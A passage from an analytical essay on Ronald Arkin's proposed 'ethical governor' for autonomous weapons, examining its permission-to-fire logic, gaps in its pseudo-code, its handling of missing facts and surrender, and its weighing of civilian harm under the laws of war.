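Anderson describes an incident that shows how much can depend on context. In August 2007, a US drone crew saw four men on a hilltop in eastern Afghanistan at two in the morning, well placed to ambush an American raiding party. No coalition troops were reported there, and the crew and their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, took the men for insurgents. The crew had begun the ten-minute missile launch sequence when Sullivan noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. In years of watching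 small Taliban units, he had never known them to exercise. He stopped the strike, and the men turned out to be American soldiers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew had been 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) and that exercise on a hilltop is 50 times more likely among American soldiers than among the Taliban. The odds that the men are insurgents then fall to 19 to 50, a probability of about 28%. The camera showed the push-ups, but only someone who knew what they meant could use that evidence. Recognition software with a class for armed men on a ridge but none for push-ups would have left λ at 0.95. The case also counts against human judgment, because several people had agreed on the wrong answer and only one of them noticed the push-ups.

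Arkin's main reply is that an expendable machine can wait or move closer, which is also his first argument for building such robots. This is a good answer when the robot is unsure and a closer look would help. It fails when the software is confident but wrong, as the crew was in the hilltop case, because nothing would prompt the robot to wait. It also fails when a person's status depends on something the robot can't observe. For example, a drone can hover beside a farmer for an hour without detecting whether he planted a bomb the night before.

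Arkin also narrowed the claim in his 2014 slides, where he proposed using such robots only on specialised missions alongside soldiers, in wars between states and not in counterinsurgency, with measures such as leaflets to keep civilians away. This would help because, as the base-rate table shows, the same software is right far more often where most of the people present are combatants. Similarly, respondents to his survey found reconnaissance the most acceptable role for robots and crowd control the least.

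However, much of Arkin's evidence of human misconduct came from US troops fighting an insurgency in Iraq in 2006. If the restriction keeps his robots out of such wars, they cannot prevent the abuses that he cited as a reason to build them. Two of his suggested missions also fit the restriction badly. Clearing rooms often means meeting families at close range, with seconds to decide. Guarding the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea seems safer because almost nobody goes there, but a cognitive scientist whom Anderson quotes said the automatic guns on trial there could not tell a child from an adult. Keeping civilians away makes such errors rarer but does not protect a child who wanders in.

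Arkin also gave technical reasons for optimism, including Brazilian police glasses said to scan 400 faces a second from up to 50 yards away. Matching a face to a list can identify a known person, but it cannot show what they are doing or whether they have given up fighting. The same slides listed fully automated discrimination in battle as an open question.

Spiegel did not think the problem was permanent. She noted that AI already classified better than most experts in parts of medicine, such as radiology, and thought that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. But the comparison is incomplete, because a radiology program can learn from scans whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed. After an air strike, an army may never reliably learn who the dead were, so engineers lack the correct answers they need to train and calibrate the software.

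### Evidence from recent wars and exercises

Public measurements of target recognition in the field are scarce. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been using Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding software. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. The drop in snow still matters, because a threshold set in clear weather won't protect people in a blizzard unless λ falls along with the accuracy.

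Newer evidence from Ukraine is more favourable, but it concerns a different task. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success in engaging targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Most of that gain comes from flying the last stretch without a radio link that the enemy can jam. The improvement shows that drones can reach targets pilots have chosen, but it does not show that they can judge whether those targets are lawful.

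A governor depends on the software's confidence dropping when its accuracy does, and none of these figures shows whether that happens. Until a designer has data showing that it does in a given set of conditions, the cautious choice is to list the weather, terrain and kinds of target for which testers have checked λ, and to have the robot treat λ as zero for any licensing fact outside that list.

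## Combining the rules and withholding fire by default

Once thresholds have turned the evidence into statements that are either true or false, the governor has to reduce those statements and all its rules to a single answer for the weapon. Arkin's 2007 report gives a formula for this answer, which he called permission to fire (PTF):

PTF(S) ⇔ [∀ c ∈ C<sub>forbidden</sub>: c(S)] AND [∃ c ∈ C<sub>obligate</sub>: c(S)]

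S is the situation, C<sub>forbidden</sub> is the set of prohibitions, and C<sub>obligate</sub> is the set of obligations. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "for at least one". Under the 2007 convention, a prohibition is true when the robot upholds it. The robot has permission to fire (PTF) exactly when the shot would respect every prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. Unless an operator overrides this result, the weapon works only when PTF is true.

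Suppose that a drone's only obligation concerns enemy convoys.

| Every prohibition upheld | At least one obligation true | Permission to fire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | A convoy on an empty road |
| True | False | False | A lone enemy motorcyclist on an empty road |
| False | True | False | A convoy parked against a hospital wall |
| False | False | False | A lone enemy motorcyclist beside the hospital |

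With m prohibitions and n obligations, there are 2<sup>m+n</sup> combinations of true and false, and only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 of them permit fire. Three rules of each type give 64 combinations, of which seven permit fire. Adding a fourth prohibition doubles the total to 128, but still only seven permit fire. Adding a fourth obligation instead raises that number to 15. A tester can run every combination in seconds, but these counts don't predict how often a robot would fire, because some combinations are common and others never occur.

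The formula has no separate term for how certain the identification is or for civilian harm. The algorithms Arkin's team published handle both in extra steps, and some versions do so more completely than others.

### From the proposed attack to the gate

In the 2009 prototype, a proposed attack passes through the following steps.

1. The evidence generator collects the proposal, the perception system's data on the target, the mission boundaries and any outside intelligence. From these it produces statements such as "the target is a convoy" and "the target is within the kill zone".
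2. It posts the statements on the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that connects the part of the governor that gathers evidence to the part that applies the rules.
3. The constraint marshaller fetches the active rules from long-term and short-term memory.
4. The constraint interpreter matches the statements to the names in the rules. It evaluates all the prohibitions and then, if none blocks the shot, the obligations.
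5. If either set fails, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the robot's actuators. The permitter removes the lethal part of the action, and the robot resumes its mission. The planning system receives the list of constraints that failed.
6. If both sets pass, the collateral damage estimator looks for an acceptable way to attack. The permitter then receives either a permission or a suppression.

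The team described a message that blocks a shot and a message that allows one, but not what the permitter does when neither arrives. If the interpreter crashes on a badly written rule, a permitter that passes every attack not explicitly suppressed would let the weapon fire, while one that requires explicit permission would not. The 2007 formula supports the stricter design, because PTF must be true before the weapon can fire, and a value that was never computed is not true.

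An engineer should also tie each permission to one attack and make it expire quickly, because conditions can change between the check and the shot. If a drone needs 40 seconds to reach its release position, a bus can drive up beside the convoy in that time. Repeating the checks immediately before release is easy and would account for the bus if the sensors detect it.

### Three versions of the algorithm

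The 2007 report, the 2009 report and the 2012 overview each include the governor's main algorithm in pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. The three versions are nearly the same but do not cover the same cases.

| Case | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identification is not certain enough | Hold fire | No branch | No branch |
| The target has surrendered or is wounded | Notify friendly forces | Notify friendly forces | Notify friendly forces |
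| The shot violates any other prohibition | Hold fire, report, replan | Hold fire, report, replan | Hold fire, report, replan |
| No obligation is true | Hold fire, continue the mission | Hold fire, continue the mission | Hold fire, continue the mission |
| No way of attacking is proportionate | No branch | No branch | Hold fire, continue the mission |

The missing branch for disproportionate attacks is the more serious gap. In the 2009 outline, "Engage Target" follows "Optimize proportionality" with no condition between them. The prototype itself probably behaved correctly, because a separate routine for calculating harm returns a failure when no weapon is acceptable, and the team describes the governor as suppressing the attack in that case. But an engineer who worked only from the main outline could build a robot that searches for a proportionate attack, finds none and fires anyway. Arkin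 and colleagues closed this gap in 2012 by adding the test "IF proportionality can be achieved".

Dropping the branch for uncertain targets does less damage. An uncertain target fails the first test, and the 2009 outline then goes to "Report status" without reaching any line that fires the weapon. The outline has no step for looking again, although the team suggests tactics for raising the certainty in the text accompanying both later versions. An omitted branch is therefore lethal only if the program would go on to fire without it.

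The later outlines have two smaller gaps. The branch for people who have surrendered or are wounded contains no instruction to hold fire, although every other written refusal does. The outlines also check the robot's authority to use force only at the start of each pass through the loop. If a commander withdraws that authority while the robot is still searching for a release position, that pass can still end in an attack.

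A careful programmer would probably notice these points. Reviewers have more reason to worry, because they have to establish what the system does in every case, including those its programmers may not have considered. When a branch exists, a reviewer can ask whether its instruction is right and a tester can check that the program follows it. Testers often measure the share of a program's branches that their tests run, which leaves out any branch nobody wrote. A test suite could therefore reach 100% branch coverage without ever presenting an uncertain target.

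A designer can avoid most of this by separating the decision to fire from the choice of what to do after a refusal. The decision becomes one expression:

FIRE ⇔ authorised AND identified AND no prohibition violated AND some obligation true AND proportionate option found

Each term starts as false, and the program must establish that it is true again for every attack. The weapon fires only when all five terms are true, which is one of 32 possible combinations. The branches for the other combinations decide only whether the robot looks again, replans, calls for help or moves on, so a forgotten branch can make the robot unhelpful but cannot make it shoot.

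### Forgotten rules

The formula requires at least one obligation to be true and every prohibition to be upheld. A robot with no obligations therefore never fires, but a robot with no prohibitions meets the second requirement automatically, which logicians call vacuous truth. A robot with a convoy rule and no prohibitions could attack a convoy anywhere, subject only to the identification check and the harm search. The harm search would be weaker too, because it also tests each release position against the prohibitions.

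This could happen without anyone deleting a rule, because the law and the mission's obligations are stored separately. If the file containing the law were corrupt and the database returned an empty list instead of an error, the marshaller would pass on nothing from that store and the interpreter would find no law violated. The obligations would still load normally, so the robot would have its orders to attack without any of the legal limits.

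Partial omissions and leftover rules follow the same pattern.

| Mistake in the rule set | Effect | How people are likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation is missing | Blocks attacks the commander wanted | The operator sees the refusal, perhaps on the first mission |
| A prohibition is missing | Allows attacks the law forbids | An investigation after the attack, if there is one |
| An old obligation is still loaded | Allows attacks that nobody now wants | An investigation after the attack, if there is one |
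| An old prohibition is still loaded | Blocks lawful attacks | The operator sees the refusal |

The governor explains its refusals, but it gives no warning when it mistakenly permits a killing, because it has found no objection to explain. Experience in the field will therefore correct a rule set that is too strict much faster than one that is too permissive.

Software can catch many of these mistakes before launch. The robot can carry a signed list of the rules it should have and stay disarmed unless the loaded rules match exactly. It can also run a few test scenes with known answers, including an attack on a hospital, and stay disarmed if the governor approves any attack it should block. Neither check helps if the lawyers and engineers never wrote a necessary rule, because that rule would be missing from the list and probably from the test scenes.

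### Missing facts

A complete set of rules can still fail if a fact is missing. If a hospital is not on any map and the drone's camera does not recognise it, the blackboard contains no statement that the target is near a hospital. The governor's behaviour then depends on how the interpreter treats a missing statement.

Many databases treat whatever they don't contain as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978. It works well for an airline timetable, where a flight that is not listed does not exist. On a battlefield, though, a system using it would conclude that there is no hospital wherever nobody has recorded one, and the hospital rule would not block an attack there.

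Arkin's team did not specify how the interpreter handles a missing statement. The interpreter was written in Lisp, where a common way of looking up an item in a list returns NIL if the item is absent. NIL also means false in Lisp, so an engineer could adopt the closed-world assumption without deciding to. Another common method stops with an error when a name has no value, and the outcome then depends on what the permitter does when it receives no message.

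Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact can make the robot hold fire or shoot, depending on where the fact belongs in a rule. If "the target is a convoy" is missing, the obligation fails and the robot holds fire. If "the hospital has lost its protection" is missing, the exception fails and the hospital stays protected. A missing fact leads to a shot only if it would have triggered a prohibition.

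One repair is to give each statement three possible values: true, false and unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how to combine them. "Unknown AND false" is false, because the second half settles the matter, while "unknown AND true" is unknown. The governor would then apply two different standards. A prohibition blocks the shot if its value is true or unknown, and an obligation supports the shot only if its value is true. Take the rule

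AttackOnHospital AND NOT LostProtection

If the robot can't tell whether a building is a hospital, and there is no sign that the building has lost its protection, the rule evaluates to unknown and blocks the shot. The same happens if the building is definitely a hospital but its legal status is unclear. The rule blocks the shot unless the building is definitely not a hospital or has definitely lost its protection.

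This logic needs a way to record what the robot does not know, because a camera that fails to recognise a hospital reports nothing. The robot's map therefore has to start with every area marked "unknown", and an area should change to "no protected site" only after someone has searched it recently with sensors that would have found one. The robot would need this evidence before it could fire.

The area someone has to search depends on the weapon. The prototype gives the GBU-12 bomb an injury radius of 2,000 feet, which makes a circle of about 1.2 square kilometres, and the Hellfire missile a radius of 20 feet, which makes a circle smaller than half a tennis court. The bomb's circle is 10,000 times the size of the missile's, so in unsearched country the requirement would rule out the bomb far more readily than the missile. Real missiles can injure people more than 20 feet away, but a larger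 weapon would still require a larger search.

The requirement also prevents some lawful attacks. Suppose a drone meets 100 lawful targets, 30 of them in areas nobody has searched. If two of the 30 are close to an unrecorded clinic, the requirement spares two clinics and gives up 28 attacks that would have harmed no protected site. With the earlier weighting of 19 to 1, the clinics count for 38 and the lost attacks for 28, so the requirement does more good than harm. If only one of the 30 is close to a clinic, the figures are 19 and 29, and it does more harm than good. The requirement breaks even when 5% of the targets in unsearched areas are close to a clinic, which is also the threshold for accepting that a building is a hospital.

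Withholding fire by default has less of a downside if the robot can search the area itself while it follows the target. The downside grows if the enemy learns that the robot won't fire into unsearched districts and parks its vehicles there. Designers should make their choice of rule explicit, because an interpreter that treats missing facts as false will treat an unrecorded clinic as if it didn't exist.

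### People who surrender or are wounded

The algorithm handles surrendered and wounded people in a branch that runs only when a shot violates a prohibition. For the branch to protect them, the rule set must include a ban on attacking people who are out of the fight. The three prohibitions that the team published from its simulations concern mission boundaries, cultural property and hospitals. The team wrote that many more were in use, and these may have included such a ban. Without one, shooting a man with his hands up in an open field would violate no prohibition, and the branch would not run.

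Even with the ban, the robot would have to recognise his surrender, and the prototypes had no perception software that could do so. It would also have to judge his conduct. Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A wounded man who keeps shooting can therefore still be attacked. The article also protects anyone whom the attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight, so a robot's failure to recognise surrender would not settle whether the attack was lawful.

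A comment in the algorithm changes the person's status to noncombatant, but the governor can lose that change when it recomputes its evidence. If a wounded man crawls behind a wall and comes out on the other side, the perception system may detect him as a new enemy soldier. An engineer would have to make the governor keep a lasting record of the changed status, track the person, and treat him as a target again only after a clear hostile act.

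Arkin designed the governor with a real attack in mind. One of the example scenarios in his 2007 report is a gun-camera video from Iraq, known as *Apache Rules the Night*, in which a US helicopter fires on three suspected insurgents. It appears to show the attack transcribed in his 2014 slides, in which a voice orders the pilot to shoot a wounded man. The Independent's *Video Shows Wounded Iraqis Being Shot by US Helicopters* (2004), which seems to describe the same footage, reports that the man had crawled from under a burning truck and quotes the order as "Hit him, hit the truck and him".

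The first attack may satisfy every rule. If the sensors then detect the man's injury, a prohibition applies and the governor follows the surrender branch, even if the people giving the orders are angry or excited.

The order named the truck as well as the man, though, which exposes a weakness in the rule. If the controller proposes the truck as its target, "The target is wounded" is false because the target is a vehicle. The man beside it then matters only in the later harm search, and only if the software counts him as someone to protect. A safer rule would cover everyone inside the weapon's damage area, not only the target.

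In a second case, the crew perceived the situation correctly but the legal advice was wrong. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) is based on leaked US military logs from Iraq. On 22 February 2007, an Apache crew with the callsign Crazyhorse was pursuing men involved in a mortar attack near Baghdad. The crew reported that the men had come out of a truck wanting to surrender. The reply cited a lawyer's advice that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew fired a Hellfire missile, which missed, then followed the men to a shack and killed them there.

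Claude Bruderlein, an expert in humanitarian policy at Harvard, told the Bureau that the advice was "ridiculous" and that the protection of people who surrender does not depend on whether the attacker can capture them. Some military lawyers read the law differently. Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, a surrender is effective only if it is genuine, clear, unconditional and feasible to accept. However, helicopter crews had accepted surrenders. On 10 January 2007 another crew fired rockets at a truck, two men got out and surrendered, and a ground unit detained them. In other cases the crew stayed overhead until troops arrived. The Crazyhorse crew stayed over the shack for about 20 minutes after the killings before leaving to refuel, so it apparently had time to wait.

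A governor would have followed whichever reading of the law its designers had stored. The lawyer's view could be stored as one line, "surrender does not apply to aircraft", and every drone with that line would repeat the mistake. The algorithm also assumes that there are friendly forces to notify. A designer should specify that the ban on firing stays in place when no friendly forces can come, even if that lets the men walk away.

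Records of such incidents can be as incomplete as the rules. The Bureau compared a military log from July 2004 with leaked footage of the same attack. The video shows a man leaving his car with his hands behind his head, a detail omitted from the log. A governor's automatic log would remove the temptation to leave out an awkward fact, but it would contain only what the perception system had recognised. If the software failed to recognise the position of the man's hands, there would be no record of it unless the robot also saved the images.

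### When withholding fire has victims

For a robot hunting convoys, wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly shooting, because a missed convoy may be found again, but holding fire can endanger people who depend on the robot to defend them.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States (FPRI, 2012) gave an example from Afghanistan. A unit came under heavy fire from small arms and rocket-propelled grenades, and its leader asked for artillery on the enemy's position. His headquarters refused because Afghan civilians were close to the fighting. He then asked for smoke rounds to hide the unit's withdrawal. Headquarters agreed, but to avoid injuring civilians the gunners had to aim a kilometre away from where he wanted the smoke, so it hid nothing. Refusing high explosive was a hard judgment, and a governor might well refuse it too. The handling of the smoke shows how a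 habit of restraint can spread to measures that carry little risk. A governor should not refuse smoke, noise and manoeuvre by default, and these should have separate, lighter rules.

*Rules of Engagement* (Amore, 2013) opens its discussion of self-defence and civilian casualties with Dakota Meyer, a US Marine who received the Medal of Honor in 2011. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers near the Afghan village of Ganjgal. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery and air support but received too little, too late. Five Americans and several of the Afghans died, and Meyer kept driving back into the ambush to bring people out. Military investigators found that negligent leadership in the operations centre that took the calls had contributed directly to the deaths. A governor would have had one advantage over that centre, because it refuses at once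 and identifies the rule, so the soldiers can quickly try something else.

In 2007 Arkin warned that rules of engagement can be too tight, leaving soldiers too inhibited to defend themselves, or too loose, leading to unjustifiable force. One of his sources, the US Army lawyer Martins, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* that the army relied too heavily on a "legislative" model, which tries to control soldiers through written rules, and that the remedy was training. The governor takes the legislative model to its limit. It won't forget a rule under fire, but it lacks the trained judgment that Martins wanted soldiers to rely on when the rules fit badly.

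Suppose that gunmen are approaching villagers and a drone is 90% sure that they are about to shoot. Its threshold is 0.95, so it holds fire. Over 100 such encounters, the gunmen would be about to shoot in 90 and innocent in ten. If each attack killed as many people as one mistaken strike, holding fire would lead to nine times as many innocent deaths as shooting. V and H are equal in this case, so the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 0.5, well below the drone's 0.95.

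A designer still has reasons to set τ above 0.5 for defensive shots. Many people think it worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one. A low threshold would also make it easy to get past the governor by claiming imminent danger, and the 90% may be poorly calibrated in the confused scenes where it matters. But the designer can't justify 0.95 by claiming that holding fire does no harm. The better response to a blocked defensive shot is to alert a person immediately, with the images and the name of the rule, and meanwhile to use whatever the robot can do without killing. An expendable machine can fly low over the gunmen, sound an alarm or drive between them and the villagers.

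The harm done by withholding fire also depends on whether people were relying on the robot. If a drone passes over an ambush and holds fire, the soldiers below are no worse off than if it had not come. But if a commander withdrew a platoon because an armed robot was guarding the road, each refusal exposes people whom the platoon would have protected. Planners therefore need to know which attacks the governor will refuse before they assign the robot to protect anyone, and the people it guards need a second means of defence that the governor does not control.

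## Weighing civilian harm against the value of the target

A shot that breaks no prohibition and meets an obligation can still be unlawful if it would kill too many civilians around a lawful target. In the Georgia Tech prototype, a component called the collateral damage estimator checks for this last, after an attack has passed the rules. It either returns a weapon and a release position or reports that no acceptable combination exists. Arkin's team based the estimator on an old principle of moral theology and a stricter modern version of that principle.

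### Double effect and double intention

The principle of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots whose attacks will certainly kill the same number of civilians. One intends the deaths in order to break the enemy's will, while the other foresees them but aims at a military target. The principle prohibits the first attack but may permit the second. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

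Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for the principle in 1949, all of which must hold at once:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that these conditions are too easy for soldiers to meet, since not wanting civilians to die is enough to satisfy the second. He added a second intention: the soldier must try to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". One of his examples is a British soldier of the First World War who shouted into cellars before throwing in grenades, in case civilians were hiding there. The warning gave any German soldiers inside a chance to shoot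 first.

Arkin and colleagues adopted this stricter version, which they call the Principle of Double Intention. They expected it to make a robot consider more options than a typical soldier would before using lethal force.

A program has no intentions, so a designer has to turn the principle into rules about targets and scores. The second and third conditions become a ban on aiming at civilians and a rule that a civilian death never improves an option's score. The estimator meets the scoring rule. Walzer's addition is harder to translate because it concerns what the attacker is willing to give up. A robot can give up its own safety with little loss, and the published search gives that safety no weight, so a position does not score lower for exposing the drone to gunfire. An attacker can also give up some of the chance of destroying the target, and the prototype falls short on this.

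### The 2009 search

These are the figures the team gave each simulated weapon for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

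The 2009 report calls the weapon parameters hypothetical, and they are no guide to how real weapons perform. The search uses them as follows.

1. It takes the most effective weapon for the target, its priority and the setting.
2. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and drops any that violate a prohibition, such as one from which the blast would damage a hospital.
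3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", and it keeps the position with the least.
4. If the carnage is too high for the target's priority, or if every position violates a prohibition, it moves to the next weapon down and repeats the process.
5. If it runs out of weapons it returns a failure, and the governor blocks the attack. Otherwise it returns the weapon and position it has found.

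The fourth step of the published outline contains a small error. It checks the carnage at the last position tested against the table of tolerated harm, when it should check the carnage at the best position, which is the one the robot would use. The best position is never worse than the last one, so the error can only make the robot reject weapons it should have accepted. If a programmer copied the outline, these refusals would depend on the order in which the software tested the positions.

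### Least harm within a weapon, but not across weapons

Suppose a convoy has priority 2, at which the prototype allows "low" collateral damage. From the best position, a GBU-12 is expected to kill one civilian, which the software rates as low. The search starts with the GBU-12 because its 90% is the highest figure in the table, and returns it because the expected harm is within the limit, without checking the Hellfire.

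The drone in the team's simulations carried four Hellfires. If each has a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is

1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.59

Suppose too that the missiles, with their much smaller blast, would harm no civilians. The drone could also fire them first and drop the bomb only if they failed.

| Plan | Chance of stopping the convoy | Expected civilian deaths |
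|---|---|---|
| GBU-12 at once | 90% | 1 |
| Four Hellfires only | 59% | 0 |
| Four Hellfires, then the GBU-12 if they fail | 96% | 0.41 |

On these figures the third plan is better than the bomb in both respects. It might not be in practice, because the trucks could scatter after the first missile. If that cut the bomb's chance to 50%, the third plan would succeed about 80% of the time, and a commander would have to choose between a surer attack and fewer deaths. The search cannot present that choice because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. It minimises harm among the positions for one weapon, and compares weapons only by effectiveness.

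The first Additional Protocol requires more than this. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL 2021) counts seven duties in its Article 57, which covers precautions in attack. One is to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, in order to avoid civilian harm and "in any event" minimise it. "Feasible" leaves room for military considerations, so a lawyer could defend choosing the bomb over the Hellfires by arguing that a plan with a 41% chance of failure is not a realistic alternative. But if the Hellfire were replaced with an imaginary missile that had an 88% chance of success and harmed nobody, the search would still return the GBU-12. Using the bomb would then mean accepting a civilian's death to raise the chance of success by two percentage points, which would be very hard to defend under Article 57 or Walzer's principle.

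The overview by Arkin and colleagues describes the estimator as maximising the chance of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage. No program can do both when the two conflict, so someone has to put one first or set a rate of exchange. One repair is to put harm first, subject to a minimum chance of success π that the commander chooses. Over every weapon w and position x that violates no prohibition and passes the harm table, the program would

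minimise H(w, x), subject to P(w, x) ≥ π

where H is the expected civilian harm and P the chance of success. With π at 0.5, the four Hellfires win. With π at 0.8, the bomb wins unless the program can also consider sequences of weapons. The computation is small, since a few weapons and a thousand positions give only a few thousand combinations. Software could also show the commander the rate of exchange. Choosing the bomb over the missiles buys 31 extra successes in 100 attacks at the price of 100 civilian lives, or a little over three lives for each additional convoy.

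Article 57 covers two other choices that the search omits. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The governor receives one target at a time from the controller, so it cannot take into account that the same supplies will cross an empty bridge further up the road. The choice of method also includes timing. If a convoy will leave a village in ten minutes, waiting may be the best precaution, but the search has no variable for time. The robot waits only when the search finds no acceptable immediate attack.

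### What the carnage figure adds up

The 2009 report describes carnage as a "utilitarian" estimate of the structural damage and of the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. The 2007 design already included enemy deaths. The team gave no weights for adding these items together, and structural damage and casualties have no common unit.

The enemy dead cause the worst trouble. Suppose that two release positions would both stop a convoy. A bomb from position A would kill twelve soldiers and no civilians, while a bomb from position B would kill eight soldiers and one civilian. If every death counts equally, A scores 12 and B scores 9, so the search prefers the position that kills the civilian. If a civilian death has weight v and a soldier's death has weight 1, the program prefers A only when

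8 + v > 12, which means v > 4

Counting soldiers' deaths is humane, because the purpose is to stop the convoy and an attack that does so with fewer deaths is better. But the legal rule on proportionality weighs only civilian loss against military advantage. A designer can respect both by ranking positions on civilian harm first and using enemy deaths only to break ties, which requires no weighting of enemy deaths against civilian harm.

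The outline also uses the same carnage figure to decide whether an attack is tolerable. A robot that followed it literally could refuse to attack a large enemy unit in an empty desert because the number of soldiers pushed the total to "too high". The headings of the team's harm table refer only to collateral damage, so the prototype may have kept separate figures for soldiers and collateral damage. An engineer working from the outline would have to make that separation explicit.

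### The table of tolerated harm

The harm the robot may accept depends on the target's priority, which people set before the mission. The 2009 report sets the following limits and describes the values as "purely hypothetical".

| Target's priority (5 is the highest) | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
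| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The table sensibly never allows less harm for a more important target than for a minor one. However, the team did not define "low", "medium" or "high", and in the convoy simulation the robot risked killing a taxi's occupants at level 2 but would not damage an apartment building. Two engineers could therefore implement the table faithfully and build robots that make different decisions about a strike expected to kill three people.

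Levels 3 and 4 tolerate the same harm, so a commander who raises a target from 3 to 4 may wrongly believe that he has changed something. Level 5 permits "high" harm, which has no upper limit. At that level the estimator never rules out an attack on grounds of harm, whether the estimate is 30 deaths or 3,000, and the search returns the most effective weapon that has a lawful release position. The International Committee of the Red Cross held in its 1987 commentary on the protocol that incidental civilian losses should never be extensive. Many military lawyers reject that as a separate test, but even on their view someone has to compare the losses with the military advantage, which the prototype does not do at level 5.

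Putting numbers in the columns would remove the ambiguity, but the columns need a limit on the worst plausible toll as well as on the average. An attack that is certain to kill one person has the same expected toll as an attack with a 1% chance of killing all 100 people on a bus and no other risk of harm. A commander might reasonably accept either one and refuse the other.

The rows also account for the target's importance but not the chance of destroying it, although a strike that is likely to succeed offers a greater advantage than one that is not. At priority 2, the table would allow one civilian death from either a single Hellfire or the GBU-12. Because the Hellfire has a 20% chance of success, that would mean an average of five deaths for each convoy destroyed, compared with 1.1 for the bomb. Dividing the expected harm by the chance of success before consulting the table would correct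 this.

### Two radii for one bomb

In the convoy simulation, the governor protected the apartment building as it did the hospital, by keeping it outside the GBU-12's radius for structural damage. This leaves residents and patients exposed, because the radius for civilian casualties is four times as long.

In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 365 people would be within 500 feet of the bomb and about 5,800 within 2,000 feet. If the software counted everyone within 2,000 feet as a casualty, it could never use the bomb in a town, but counting only people in damaged buildings would miss everyone in the streets beyond. If the bomb injured just 1% of the people between 500 and 2,000 feet away, that would be about 55 people, far more than the taxi could hold.

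The team did not explain how the estimator turned the larger circle into a number of victims. Using the smaller radius for people indoors is reasonable because walls shelter them, but a designer would then have to know who is outside and how much the windows matter. A better model gives each person a probability of injury that falls with distance and depends on shelter, then adds up the probabilities.

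### How armies estimate harm

Armies already use software and tables to estimate the physical harm a strike would cause. In 2009 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which divides the estimate into five levels. Analysts first make a broad check for civilian objects near the target. If they find any, they move on to the size of the target, the weapon, and refinements such as the fuse and the type of building nearby. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using tables of how many people occupy different kinds of building by day and by night.

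American analysts try to keep the harmful effects away from civilians before they count anyone, whereas the prototype's 2009 search starts with the most powerful weapon. The American method has openly stated limits. It does not account for weapons that malfunction or for unknown people passing through the area, so it would miss a taxi that drives up after the estimate. A robot that looks again just before releasing its weapon could do better at detecting such late arrivals.

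The estimate of civilian deaths determines who must approve a strike, but it does not settle whether the strike is proportionate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Marc Garlasco, then a Pentagon targeting official, a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, while lower commanders could approve those below the cut-off. Human Rights Watch reported in *Off Target* (2003) that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders missed them, though some killed civilians. Planners had an explicit threshold for civilian deaths, but nothing comparable forced them to adjust the expected military advantage as the failures accumulated.

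Cut-offs also change with policy. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than earlier rules allowed. According to the newspaper, the military often estimated how many civilians were present from mobile phone use across a neighbourhood, without watching the building. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said that its forces followed the law. An army with governors on its drones could make the same change by editing one table, and every drone would apply the new limit the next time it proposed a strike.

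### Whether any program can judge proportionality

In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, says proportionality is even harder for machines than telling civilians from fighters. The protocol forbids harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and no sensor can measure the expected advantage.

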